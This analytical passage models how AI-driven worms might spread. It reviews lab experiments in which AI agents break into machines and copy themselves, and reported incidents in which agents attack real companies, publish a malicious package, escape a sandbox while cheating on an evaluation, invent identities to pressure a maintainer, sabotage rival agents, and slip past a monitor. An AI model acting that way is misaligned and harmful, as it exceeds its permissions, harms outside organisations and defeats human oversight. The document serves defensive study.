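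Suppose 990 machines have 2 connections each and 10 have 200. The average of k is about 4 and the average of k² is about 404, so the threshold is about 0.01. If every machine had 4 connections, the threshold would be 0.25, about 25 times higher.

Let k be the number of connections a machine has. The threshold vanishes if the average of k² grows without limit as the network gets larger, while the average of k does not. This happens in many scale-free networks, where the share of machines with k connections is proportional to k^(−γ), with γ between 2 and 3. In *Absence of epidemic threshold in scale-free networks with connectivity correlations*, Boguñá, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani proved that the threshold vanishes in these networks whether or not well-connected machines tend to link to one another, provided the networks have no other structure.

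Even without a threshold, an outbreak can be small. In the 2001 model, where machines average 6 connections, a λ of 0.05 is less than a third of the threshold for a uniform network, yet the infection persists in about 0.25% of machines. This would explain the puzzle in the virus records. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani also wrote that nobody had seen a virus grow exponentially in the wild. Code Red grew exponentially later that year, but it scanned at random instead of spreading through contacts.

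Real networks are finite, which limits k and keeps the average of k² finite, so there is always some threshold. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani accept this, but calculate that for a network of 10,000 machines with γ at 2.5, the threshold is still close to ten times lower than uniform mixing implies. The review *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) also warns against using finite size as a reason to ignore uneven connections.

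The shape of real networks is a more serious problem. In *Finite epidemic thresholds in fractal scale-free 'large-world' networks*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2008) constructed a scale-free network that has an epidemic threshold, so counting each machine's connections is not always enough to tell whether a threshold exists. Balthrop and colleagues found no scale-free structure in four networks that worms or viruses could use: internet addresses, shared administrator accounts, email address books and email traffic. But Ebel, Mielsch and Bornholdt found a scale-free pattern in email in their 2002 paper, *Scale-free topology of e-mail networks*. For outgoing messages, the pattern was clear only when the analysis included addresses outside the organisation.

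Balthrop and colleagues add that the relevant network depends on how the malware finds targets. The same computers form an almost fully connected network for a worm that scans IP addresses and a much sparser one for a virus that reads email address books. The threshold can therefore vanish for infections that follow contacts, but this has little bearing on random scanners like Code Red or Witty.

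In *Thresholds for virus spread on networks*, Draief, Ganesh and Massoulié show a more general result that covers both cases. An outbreak with few initial infections stays small if the removal rate divided by the infection rate per connection is larger than the network's spectral radius, which is the largest eigenvalue of the table showing which machines connect to which. In a fully connected network of n machines, the spectral radius is n − 1, which gives the familiar condition that K must be smaller than g.

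These results affect which machines are worth protecting. In a scale-free network, immunising the best-connected machines can stop an outbreak. In the networks that Balthrop and colleagues measured, defenders would have needed to immunise about 10% of the address-book network and 87% of the email-traffic network. Balthrop and colleagues preferred to limit how many new machines any computer can contact per second, which lowers the contact rate whatever the layout. By their estimate, a limit of about one new web server per second would have slowed Nimda's attacks on web servers 400-fold with little effect on ordinary users. Such a limit works only if a worm makes new connections much faster than people do.

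### Watching addresses that nobody uses

Random scanning helps defenders detect a worm. Most addresses it tries have no vulnerable machine behind them, and many are unused. Researchers can use a block of unused addresses as a network telescope, recording whatever arrives there and treating nearly all of it as suspicious. In *Monitoring and Early Warning for Internet Worms*, Zou, Gao and colleagues proposed using an epidemic model to pick out the trend of a growing worm in such data.

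A larger telescope detects an infected machine sooner on average. If the telescope covers a share p of all addresses and the machine tries r addresses per second, its first attempt reaches the telescope after an average of 1/(r p) seconds. For r = 10, Moore and colleagues give an average of 25.6 seconds with 1/256 of all addresses and 1.82 hours with 1/65,536. A small telescope also makes the outbreak appear to start later than it did. The total number of attempts gives only the product r N, not r or N separately.

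These calculations assume that the worm has no bias towards or away from the telescope. CodeRedII made most of its attempts near machines it had already infected, so a single telescope elsewhere saw only a fraction of them. Zou, Gong and Towsley (2005) conclude in *The Monitoring And Early Detection Of Internet Worms* that defenders should spread monitored addresses as widely as possible for worms that do not scan uniformly. In a model by Abu Rajab and colleagues, one large block of monitored addresses took 940 time steps to detect an infected machine with near certainty, while 512 scattered blocks of the same total size took 230. Placing the blocks near vulnerable machines reduced this to 33 steps with partial knowledge of where those machines were and 9 with full knowledge.

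Spreading out the telescope does not help against a worm that contacts only machines already known to exist, because it would not try unused addresses. Weaver and colleagues warned in 2003 that a worm following contacts might look normal at each machine, since it tries only machines its host already talks to. They suggested that defenders might need sensors throughout the network to notice the overall pattern. The same would apply to an AI agent that chose its targets from what it found on each machine.

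## What happened when AI agents were allowed to spread in test networks?

In 2026, AI agents copied themselves or other AI models from machine to machine in several closed test networks. Only one of the experiments described here was large and long enough to give a useful growth curve. In that experiment, a worm took about five days to reach half of a 33-machine network. The others mostly measured how often an agent could set up a working copy on another machine. In every experiment, researchers told the agent to spread and gave it targets it had a reasonable chance of getting into.

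### A week on a 33-machine network

Guan and colleagues built an imitation company network from 33 virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. These servers, workstations and small connected devices ran old and new versions of Windows and Linux. The worm started as a single copy on an extra machine and ran for seven days without human control. The researchers repeated this 15 times. To keep the worm off the real internet, they placed the barriers on the host computers that ran the virtual machines, where the worm had no access.

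The worm could change its own code, so its logs were not reliable evidence of where it had spread. Separate programs checked each machine directly, and the researchers counted a machine only if the logs and the checks agreed. They recorded whether the worm had correctly identified the planted weakness, whether it had gained administrator control, and whether a new copy was running independently.

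On average, the worm identified the weaknesses of 31.3 of the 33 machines, took over 23.1 (70% of the network) and had a working copy on 20.4. Guan and colleagues write that it took over 73.8% of the network, but they divided 23.1 by 31.3, leaving out machines whose weaknesses the worm never found. Their figure for machines carrying a copy, 61.8%, is a share of all 33.

The longest line of copies averaged about five generations and reached seven in two of the runs. Results varied a fair amount. The run that the researchers present as representative, in which the agents took over 27 machines in five generations, was better than average.

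The worm succeeded in 44% of its attempts to take over a machine. In two thirds of the failures, it found the right weakness and chose a suitable approach but wrote faulty code. In another quarter, it looked for the right kind of weakness but didn't find exactly where it was. Other copies could try the same machine again later, which is how the worm took over most of the network despite these failures.

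The 44% figure understates the worm's success on the average machine, because difficult machines collected many failed attempts while the worm took over easy ones quickly. When Guan and colleagues gave each machine equal weight, the worm succeeded 52% of the time against documented software flaws and 55% of the time against more general weaknesses such as bad settings and default passwords. This supports their argument that an agent is not limited to catalogued flaws. The worm also took over additional machines with flaws published after its model was trained.

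Once the worm controlled a machine, it started a new copy there 88% of the time, but software written by the researchers did most of the installation. They added this software because the agent had kept making errors when it tried to install itself unaided, and they left the agent to deal with problems.

Earlier evaluations had mostly found models of this size too weak for such attacks. One evaluation that Guan and colleagues cite placed all 17 models it covered, large and small, in a "green zone" for cyber offence. Guan and colleagues attribute their different result largely to the software around the model, which gave it information it lacked and kept it organised. If they are right, testing a model alone can badly underestimate what a worm built around it can do.

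### Was the growth really linear?

Guan and colleagues report that the number of infected machines rose at a constant rate at first, then more slowly as the worm ran into the limits of the network and the machines hardest to take over. They say the worm took about five days to reach half the network. If that means half the machines had a working copy, the worm added about 3.3 machines a day until then and about 2 a day afterwards.

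A classic logistic curve with the same starting point and halfway point would have predicted too few infections early on and too many later. By a rough calculation, its doubling time would be about a day. It would have only about 3 of the 33 machines infected after two days, where steady growth gives 6 or 7. After seven days it would have about 27, where the real average was 20.4. Steady growth could arise if, for example, the copies had to share a limited supply of computing power.

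With linear growth, each doubling also takes longer than the last. At 3.3 machines a day, going from one machine to two takes about 7 hours, and going from 8 to 16 takes nearly two and a half days.

The straight line may be misleading because it is an average over 15 runs, and averaging outbreaks that take off at different times can make exponential growth look straighter than it was in any single run. The network was also small. Going from one infected machine to 33 takes only about five doublings, and saturation would slow the last of these. An experiment of this size can show that a worm spreads slowly, but it isn't a strong test of which equation describes its spread.

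The agents clearly spread slowly. If each successful attempt took over a different machine, 23.1 takeovers at a 44% success rate imply about 52 attempts in a week, or seven or eight a day across all the copies. A single copy of Code Red tried about six addresses every second. Most of those attempts found nothing to infect, so the comparison is loose, but it shows that each attempt takes an agent much longer. Guan and colleagues attribute the slow pace to the hundreds of requests to the language model that each target required.

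### How easy was the network?

The researchers acknowledge that the test conditions were favourable to the worm. Every machine had a weakness, so the worm never spent hours on one with no way in. If only one machine in ten were vulnerable, the worm could not tell which, and failed attempts took as long as successful ones, it would find victims about ten times more slowly. Random scanners also waste most of their attempts, but each attempt takes very little time.

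Every machine could contact every other, which Guan and colleagues describe as a worst case. The experiment therefore had uniform mixing by design. Firewalls between departments, which many real networks have, would have reduced the number of machines each copy could reach.

The worm spread on a network with no antivirus software or active firewall, and nobody cleaned or disconnected infected machines, so the removal rate was zero. The results therefore give some idea of the contact rate, but they can't be used to estimate the reproduction number, which also depends on the removal rate. The worm did not hide its activity, which followed patterns that ordinary monitoring software could look for, so a defended network might have detected it early.

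The worm's computing power was also partly artificial. Its language model needs a powerful graphics processor, or GPU, and the researchers had 30 for several copies of the network running at once. They sent all the worm's requests to a shared pool, including those from the five machines that were supposed to have their own GPUs. They acknowledge that this may make the spread look faster than it would be for a worm that started with one GPU and had to capture more. In a separate test with real GPUs attached, the worm set up a full copy, including the language model, in 22 of 32 attempts.

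However, an adaptive worm could do more than these results show. The model dated from 2025 and was small enough to run on one GPU. Most of its failures were coding errors, which Guan and colleagues expect to become less common as models improve.

### Copying a whole model to another server

The worm in the main network runs never had to install its own language model, but the agents in an experiment from Palisade Research, an AI safety group based in Berkeley, did. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the address of a single server and told it to break in, copy a language model and the software around it onto the server, and start the model. They counted a run as a success if the new copy answered requests. This was an easier standard than continued spread because the copy did not have to attack anything else.

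Only Qwen models copied themselves. The commercial models, Claude and GPT, installed a copy of Qwen instead, so their results are evidence only of their skill at spreading a model.

The table compares some of these results with those of Guan and colleagues. The Palisade figures exclude runs where the model refused the task. For the other worm, the last column is the product of its two rates.

| Model or worm | Took control of the target | Then set up a working copy | Did both |
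|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 64% | 30% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 57% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 83% | 81% |
| Worm built by Guan and colleagues | 44% | 88% | 39% |

The worm on the 33-machine network had the most trouble getting into machines, while the larger Qwen model had the most trouble setting up a copy once it was in. This difference probably has more to do with how the two experiments were set up than with the models, because Palisade's targets were easier to break into and its agents had to move a large model without software written for the purpose.

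The samples are small. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 16 of 48 runs, which is compatible with a true success rate of about 22% to 47%. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of its 124 runs, and its success rate falls from 19% to 7% if refusals count as failures. The lower figure is arguably the better estimate for an unmodified model, since a copy that refuses to continue doesn't spread any further.

Newer models produced working copies much more often. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, did so in 6% of runs, compared with 81% for Opus 4.6, from February 2026. Opus 4 already took control of the target in every run, so all of the improvement was in copying and starting the model. Among the smaller open-weight models, Qwen3.5-35B never produced a working copy in 25 runs, while its successor of the same size did so in 4 of 31.

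These percentages are hard to compare with earlier ones. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 Fudan University experiment in which a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters replicated in 70% of attempts. That rate is higher than any of the newer Qwen models achieved, but the Fudan researchers gave the agent direct access to the target, so it didn't need to break in.

### A chain across three continents

A worm's copies must do more than answer requests, so Air and colleagues also tested whether copies could make further copies. In most of these tests, they saved the state of a successfully infected machine and started an attack on a new target from there. With refusals again excluded, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9% of runs at the second step and 6% at the third.

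The targets were different at each step, so the fall from 19% to 9% to 6% doesn't show that copies got worse with each generation. Agents took control of their targets more often at the later steps than at the first. At both later steps, the most common failure was that the agent took control of the target but never got a second agent running to copy the model.

Restarting from saved successes also hides how rarely a whole chain would work. If the three rates applied in sequence, with one try at each step, a whole chain would succeed about once in 900 attempts. A worm that kept retrying or used a more capable model would succeed more often.

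Palisade ran one complete chain without saved states. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on a server in Canada, and it copied itself to servers in the United States, Finland and India. Each copy launched the next without human help. The sequence took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per step, and the last copy was still working when the researchers stopped it.

This is good evidence that a chain is possible, but 54 minutes is not a doubling time, because each copy had only one new target and the total grew by one machine at a time. The figure also comes from a sequence in which every step worked and each copy already knew its target's address. A growth rate would have to include the time spent on failed attempts and on finding targets.

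The worm on the 33-machine network averaged five generations in seven days, or more than a day for each. It had to search for machines, and often failed. That pace is probably a better guide than the 54 minutes to how fast an agent would spread through an organisation, though this network had no defences either.

Air and colleagues describe several other limits. Each target had a single, fairly simple weakness and stored login details in a place where real websites rarely keep them. The target also needed enough GPU memory to run the model, which few servers on the internet have. They think the main obstacle to this kind of spread outside a laboratory is probably finding servers that have suitable hardware and that an agent can break into. In an epidemic model, this means that susceptible hosts may be scarce and an agent may need a long time to find each one.

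The model's size also slows its spread. The files for Qwen3.5-122B take up about 119 gigabytes, so copying them would take at least 16 minutes at one gigabit per second and more than two and a half hours at 100 megabits per second. The experts quoted by Live Science pointed out that the transfer could also be detected.

### Anthropic's tests on cheap devices

Zhou and Freeman studied whether AI could spread on hardware far weaker than a GPU server. Their study consisted of several separate tests, and much of the later argument was about how far the results could be combined.

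In one test, a model with 9 billion parameters tried to get a language model running on nine types of unfamiliar machine and succeeded on eight. According to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, the machines ranged from a small hobbyist board to a desktop computer with a powerful GPU, and the model installed on them was a different one, with 8 billion parameters.

The researchers also tested whether cheap devices could run a capable model. They bought 15 Android TV boxes for about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for a model with 26 billion parameters, so they divided the model among all 15. It ran at 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second. The researchers divided the model themselves, so this tested the hardware rather than an AI agent's ability to replicate.

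At that speed, a 500-token reply takes about 21 minutes, and a hundred such replies take a day and a half. The worm on the 33-machine network needed hundreds of requests for each target. A worm that did all its reasoning on TV boxes would be extremely slow unless it needed far fewer requests or could make many at once. This is consistent with Zhou and Freeman's expectation that this kind of replicator would take days to double.

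Even a very large outbreak would have modest computing power. 华尔街见闻 describes the researchers' calculation for a network the size of Kimwolf, which has more than two million hijacked devices, mostly cheap TV boxes and routers. In groups of 15, that many devices could run about 133,000 copies of the model at once, which together would do roughly the work of 40 high-end data-centre GPUs.

The test closest to an actual worm used eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices behind a firewall. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that the researchers started an AI worm on one machine and tasked it with finding the others, copying itself to them and setting up a working AI model on each. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other.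 It was the only open-weight model in the test to complete every step. Smaller models could do many of the steps individually but made mistakes when combining them.

With only five trials, four successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 38% to 96%. Still, GLM-5.2 reached 39 of 40 machines in total, which makes it fairly clear that it could do the task under these conditions.

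Although GLM-5.2 could complete the cycle, it was not copying itself. The emulated devices were much too small to run it, so it directed the process from a separate server and installed a model with 8 billion parameters on them. Zhou and Freeman roughly estimate that if small models keep improving at their past rate, they will reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026.

They also tested whether copies could learn from earlier ones. According to Nolan, the first generation of small models completed the setup task 45% of the time. Later generations could use notes left by earlier ones, and the best generation completed the task 84% of the time. Comparing the first generation with the best one may overstate the typical gain, and setup is only one part of spreading. If everything else stayed the same, the improvement would multiply the contact rate by about 1.9 at most, which would still differ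 from a model that keeps the rate fixed.

### Which objections matter for the rate of spread?

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Linux distribution Rocky Linux and heads the software company CIQ, argued on X that Anthropic's experiments involved no self-replication, hacking or agency. He called the experiment "engineered to succeed". According to Nolan, Kurtzer complained that the researchers' own testing software had launched the AI programs, that the researchers had explicitly told the programs to spread, and that the target devices required no login.

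The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) lists similar objections from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and from Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register, a technology news site. In its summary, the critics argue that the tests were simplified, ran the controlling model elsewhere and did not show self-replication. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, was more favourable, calling the study a reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

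The critics and the researchers agree about many of the facts. Zhou and Freeman describe their evaluations as simplified and say the missing login makes their result an upper bound on real-world success. They also disclose the separate server. Saxton (2026) quotes them in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* as writing "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". The two sides mainly disagree about whether success at separate parts of the task justifies a warning that the whole task may be months away. That depends on how quickly small models improve, which the device trials did not measure.

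Some of the objections have little to do with how fast an outbreak would grow. Epidemic models don't include motive, so the growth curve is the same whether or not the agents were told to spread. Whether the process should be called "self-replication" matters mainly for arguments about AI escaping human control.

The complaint about testing software could matter more if the software had to launch later copies of the AI, because the outbreak would then stop without it and the contact rate outside the test would be zero. Launching only the first copy is unimportant, since somebody has to release the first copy of any worm. 华尔街见闻 reports that the AI handled the whole cycle itself, including starting the next generation. In the Palisade study, software usually restarted the agent between steps, but the chain across four servers ran without that help.

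The missing login directly affects the contact rate. If only one device in 20 lacked a login, and the agent could not get into the rest, about 19 in 20 of its attempts would fail. An agent that could get past some logins would do better, but the device trials did not test that. Kimwolf's size suggests that poorly protected devices are common, but it does not show that two million of them would accept a connection without a login.

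The separate server is probably the most serious problem in estimating a growth rate from these trials. A server can run a large model quickly, so the trials left out the delay of running the model on the devices. It also gave the outbreak a central point that someone could switch off, whereas Zhou and Freeman are concerned about a replicator without one. Guan and colleagues also relied on shared computing in their main runs. Palisade's open-weight agents ran on the machines they infected, but each had only one target. None of these experiments shows how fast a population of AI worms would grow if it had to supply all its own computing power.

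Monitoring affects the removal rate. In remarks to The Guardian quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, the offensive security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly compared many of the Palisade study's test environments to "soft jelly" and said the results might look far less alarming in a company with even a medium level of monitoring. Air and colleagues accept that their targets lacked the defences a real organisation would have. A test with those defences switched on would need to record how long each machine stayed infected and how many others it reached in that time.

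## Has an AI agent spread on its own outside a test?

Nobody appears to have documented an AI agent spreading from machine to machine outside a test. Markus Limacher of the Swiss security firm InfoGuard wrote in *AI Worms* on 31 July 2026 that no AI worm had been seen outside a laboratory. The main disclosures AI developers published over the next two months do not describe such a case either.

They do describe agents breaking into real organisations' systems during security tests. An agent can do that from the server where it started, without copying itself. Criminals and spies have also used AI agents in intrusions, but people chose the victims. Shai-Hulud, the best-known self-spreading program of recent years, did not contain an AI agent.

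### Anthropic's four incidents

In July 2026 Anthropic searched 141,006 of its test runs for cases where a Claude model might have reached the internet. It found three incidents, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). All three began as capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a machine and find a hidden piece of text. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

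- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the exercise's fictional target. It did this in four separate runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used stolen credentials to get further into that company's infrastructure.
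- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after working out that the company was real.

The first search missed some transcripts. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident among them, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first filter picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

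A search that uses Claude to look for misconduct by Claude could miss some of it. Anthropic found that one of its other monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify the whole episode as a simulation. Still, the wider search found all four known cases again, so it probably would have caught an agent that repeatedly copied itself across outside machines.

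Anthropic says that Claude did not "exfiltrate itself" in any of the first three incidents. It has examined the fourth less closely, but reports that a single instance of Claude worked alone in every run across all four incidents.

The PyPI package came closest to looking like an outbreak because it infected 15 systems from one source in an hour. But Anthropic does not report that any of those systems passed the package on. PyPI's security systems removed it automatically.

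These searches don't show how likely an agent with internet access is to attack an outsider. The first three incidents occurred in six of the 141,006 runs searched, or about one in 23,500, but that total includes every run where Claude could have had access, and Anthropic does not say how many actually did. The 481 million transcripts are an even worse denominator because they include a great deal of work unrelated to security.

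### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI (2026) disclosed a much larger incident on 21 July, in which its models got out of an isolated test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a hard security evaluation called ExploitGym, and according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they were mainly trying to cheat on it.

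OpenAI says in its technical report that agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers between 11 and 13 July. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one server to having high-level access across several groups of servers. Agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters on 19 July.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, intending them to work separately. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them used a message board the agents had improvised, and about 700 went on to join the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

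More than 50 agents joined the board within a few hours of the first message, and hundreds more followed over the next three days. This was recruitment, although a graph of the numbers would look rather like an epidemic curve. OpenAI had started every agent, and part of the rise came from new batches it launched on 10 and 11 July. An agent that joined changed what it was working on but didn't add to the total number of agents.

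The intrusion also had about 17 attacking agents for every server on which they ran code. With a worm, each infected machine adds to the number of attackers, whereas these agents ran on computing power that OpenAI was paying for. The 13 hours therefore show how quickly a large and well-supplied group can move inside one organisation, but they are a poor guide to how quickly a population that has to capture its own hardware would grow.

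OpenAI reports no agent copying itself or its model onto an outside machine. Unlike Anthropic, it does not explicitly rule this out.

OpenAI has disclosed some smaller cases too. In a July update, it said its models had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face incident, and a few more accounts during other evaluations. The Tunisian website Noqta reports that OpenAI disclosed a further incident, at an outside testing partner, on 4 August. Neither OpenAI's update nor Noqta's report mentions replication.

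### A test with the internet left on

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), by contrast, gave its agents internet access on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a security exercise in July 2026. In 10 of them, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

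In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities and used them to press the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. One agent left behind accounts and instructions, which later agents found and used. Copies of a worm might learn from earlier copies in a similar way, but AISI had launched all of these agents itself. AISI reports no cases of agents copying themselves, and no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing.

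The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases of agents misbehaving. The total includes agents that faked results or otherwise went against their users' wishes, so it isn't a count of agents that reached outside systems, let alone spread.

### When people direct the agents

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the intrusions, AI agents did much of the work, while people set the targets and reviewed what the agents stole.

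Some of these campaigns reached many victims quickly. A criminal group broke into one software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. In another part of the same operation, AI agents did nearly all the work as the attackers collected login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

An epidemic model would still not suit most of this activity. The 200 customers lost data because they shared a supplier, and none of them became a source of further attacks. The number of victims in such a campaign depends on how many targets the operators choose and how fast their agents work. It doesn't grow exponentially unless the victims' machines start attacking others.

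One case came a little closer to that. The attackers stole a victim's key to a commercial AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, so one victim's resources helped create the next victims. But people were still in charge, and the victim could have cut off that access by cancelling the key.

### Three agents and one server

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) also describes an experiment in which AI agents used "self-replicating malware" against each other. Despite that phrase, the experiment was not a worm outbreak.

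The researchers gave three instances of the same Claude model access to one server and asked each to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. The instances started with no information about each other. The researchers watched for four hours and ran the experiment 120 times for each model they tested.

Each model soon assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing it and began to sabotage them. The models disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that kept shutting down rival programs, and disguised their own code as another agent's. None of Anthropic's examples includes a program copying itself to a new machine.

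The outcome of the conflicts depended heavily on the model. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, although it sometimes locked the others out first. With two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or without a resolution.

This is useful evidence about motive, because nobody had asked the agents to attack anything. Ordinary instructions that happened to conflict were enough to make them do it. Anthropic says something it had seen in real use inspired the experiment, so the situation may not be far-fetched. The result might help estimate how often outbreaks would begin, but not the contact rate, because the agents already had permission to use the one machine they were fighting over and had no reason to look for others.

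The agents' goals in the real incidents were similarly narrow. Anthropic found no evidence that its models had any goal beyond the exercises they had been given. At OpenAI, 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board came from a set of 198 that no model had ever solved. Some of OpenAI's agents later collected credentials and access for the group's general use, which is a broader aim. But copying themselves elsewhere would not obviously have helped with any of these tasks, which may be partly why none of the agents is reported to have done it.

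The tendency to take harmful actions can also change from one model to the next. In a simulated repeat of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about applying these figures to real situations because, before doing harm, the models always wrote that the environment seemed to be simulated.

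### Shai-Hulud spread through trusted accounts

Shai-Hulud, which appeared in September 2025, is a better example of recent self-spreading software. It spread through npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages, which are pieces of code that developers build into their own programs. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched the developer's computer for credentials. If it found ones that allowed it to publish to npm, it published infected versions of the developer's own packages, which other people then installed.

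Researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks judged with moderate confidence that a language model had written part of the worm. But the worm followed fixed instructions after its release, so it can be modeled as an ordinary worm.

GitHub, which owns npm, learned of the outbreak on 14 September. Two days later the security journalist Brian Krebs reported at least 187 infected packages, and on 23 September the US cybersecurity agency CISA put the number at more than 500. GitHub removed the packages and blocked uploads that matched the worm. A new version appeared in late November and infected several hundred more packages. The security company Wiz found over 25,000 public code repositories, across about 350 user accounts, that this second wave had created to hold stolen data.

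None of these figures gives a growth rate, because the rise from 187 to 500 partly reflects how fast researchers were finding infected packages, and GitHub was removing them at the same time. The size of the outbreak also depends on what counts as a host. Wiz's figures average about 70 repositories per account, so the outbreak would be about 70 times larger in a model that counted repositories instead of accounts.

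Shai-Hulud's contact rate depended on how often people and automated systems installed an infected package, how many of their machines held publishing credentials, and how many packages those credentials covered. All of these vary widely. For example, one package infected in September had about two million downloads a week, while many others on npm have hardly any. The contact-rate formula for random scanners like Code Red doesn't apply because Shai-Hulud didn't spread by trying network addresses.

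Uniform mixing is therefore a bad assumption for this kind of worm, and network models with a few very well-connected members fit it better. Network telescopes would not have detected it, because they don't detect worms that don't scan.

The removal rate also works differently. Code Red's victims had to clean their machines one by one, but GitHub could withdraw hundreds of infected packages for everyone at once. A model should treat that as a sudden drop in infected packages instead of a steady percentage removed per hour. Withdrawing a package doesn't clean computers that have already installed it, though, or cancel credentials the worm has stolen.

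Shai-Hulud may be a better guide than Code Red to how an AI agent would find its hosts. Agents used exposed credentials in the Hugging Face intrusion, and in the PyPI and AISI incidents an agent tried to reach other people's machines through public software. However, the research model still used scanning, and went through 9,000 targets.

### Which numbers come from the field?

Researchers have measured real outbreaks of worms that don't use AI, but most of the numbers an epidemic model needs for AI agents come from test networks or don't exist.

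| Quantity | Worms without AI | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Susceptible hosts | Field estimates for several worms | No estimate |
| Contact rate | Field data | Laboratory data only |
| Removal rate | Some field data | No data, but some detection times from the field |
| Reproduction number | Calculated from field data | No estimate |
| Generations | Many in real outbreaks | Up to seven in the laboratory, none reported in the field |

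The scan of 9,000 targets is the closest thing to field data on susceptible hosts. It led to one break-in, but we can't estimate the share of vulnerable targets from that because Anthropic does not say how hard the model tried each one. The model was also looking for a way to finish its exercise, and a worm with a different aim might have chosen other targets. The scan was small by the standards of past worms. A copy of Code Red tried that many addresses in about 25 minutes, whereas the runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted 10 to 34 hours.

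The Hugging Face figures include a count of servers and a length of time, but they can't be used to estimate a contact rate for host-to-host spread. OpenAI does not report that any of the 41 servers infected another on its own.

There is more evidence on how long people take to notice an intrusion by an AI agent, but the times vary widely. PyPI removed the malicious package in about an hour. AISI received an alert on 28 July, up to three days after the unsanctioned behaviour began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its servers and disclosed it within five days of the first code execution. Eight days after that first execution, OpenAI got the alert that led it to the same intrusion, although it had noticed signs of trouble earlier. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident, and the two affected organisations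 it had made contact with by the end of July had not noticed anything.

These times are not removal rates, because Anthropic's agents had all stopped long before anyone found out what they had done. One called off its own attack, and the others stopped when their test runs ended. A worm might have kept going, but one that infected thousands of machines would probably attract attention sooner than a single agent in one company's database. The true average could also be longer, since the recorded cases include only those that somebody eventually found.

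## Which assumptions fail when the worm can reason?

All five approximations behind the logistic equation get worse when an AI agent drives the worm. So does a sixth, that the worm spreads to as many machines as it can, which nobody needed to state for Code Red. Reasoning takes time and slows an outbreak, shared discoveries can speed it up, and other changes mainly make a forecast less certain. Most of the measurements come from the 33-machine experiment, so they describe one worm on one undefended network.

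| Classic assumption | What an adaptive worm changes | Effect on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed susceptible hosts | The worm may find several ways into a machine and can keep trying | Higher and less certain ceiling |
| Instant infection | A new copy needs time to work through its first target | Slower growth |
| Constant contact rate | Success depends on the target, on earlier notes and on computing power | Faster or slower, sometimes within one outbreak |
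| Independent copies | Copies share discoveries and divide up targets | Usually faster, with bigger differences between outbreaks |
| Uniform mixing, with spread as the only aim | An agent may pick a few machines and ignore the rest | Lower curve that no longer measures harm |

### How many machines are susceptible?

The number of machines an adaptive worm can infect depends on both how long it keeps trying and how capable the agent is.

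The experiment by Guan and colleagues shows that the boundary between susceptible and non-susceptible machines can be blurred. Across the 15 runs, the worm took over the easiest machine in all 15 of its attempts. It took over the two hardest once each, in 49 and 54 attempts. A model has to count those two as either susceptible or not, and the right choice may depend on whether the outbreak lasts a week or a month. The infection curve could also seem to level off and then rise slowly, as copies return to machines that earlier copies gave up on.

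In 10 of the 15 runs, a setup error made one machine impossible to take over, so the worm could reach at most 32 machines, slightly fewer than the researchers had assumed. Someone forecasting an outbreak on an unfamiliar network would know far less about it than the researchers knew about theirs.

Machines can also become susceptible during an outbreak. For five of the 33, the planned way in was a password that the worm first had to find on another machine. Three had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. When given published information about those flaws, the worm took control in 41 of 67 attempts.

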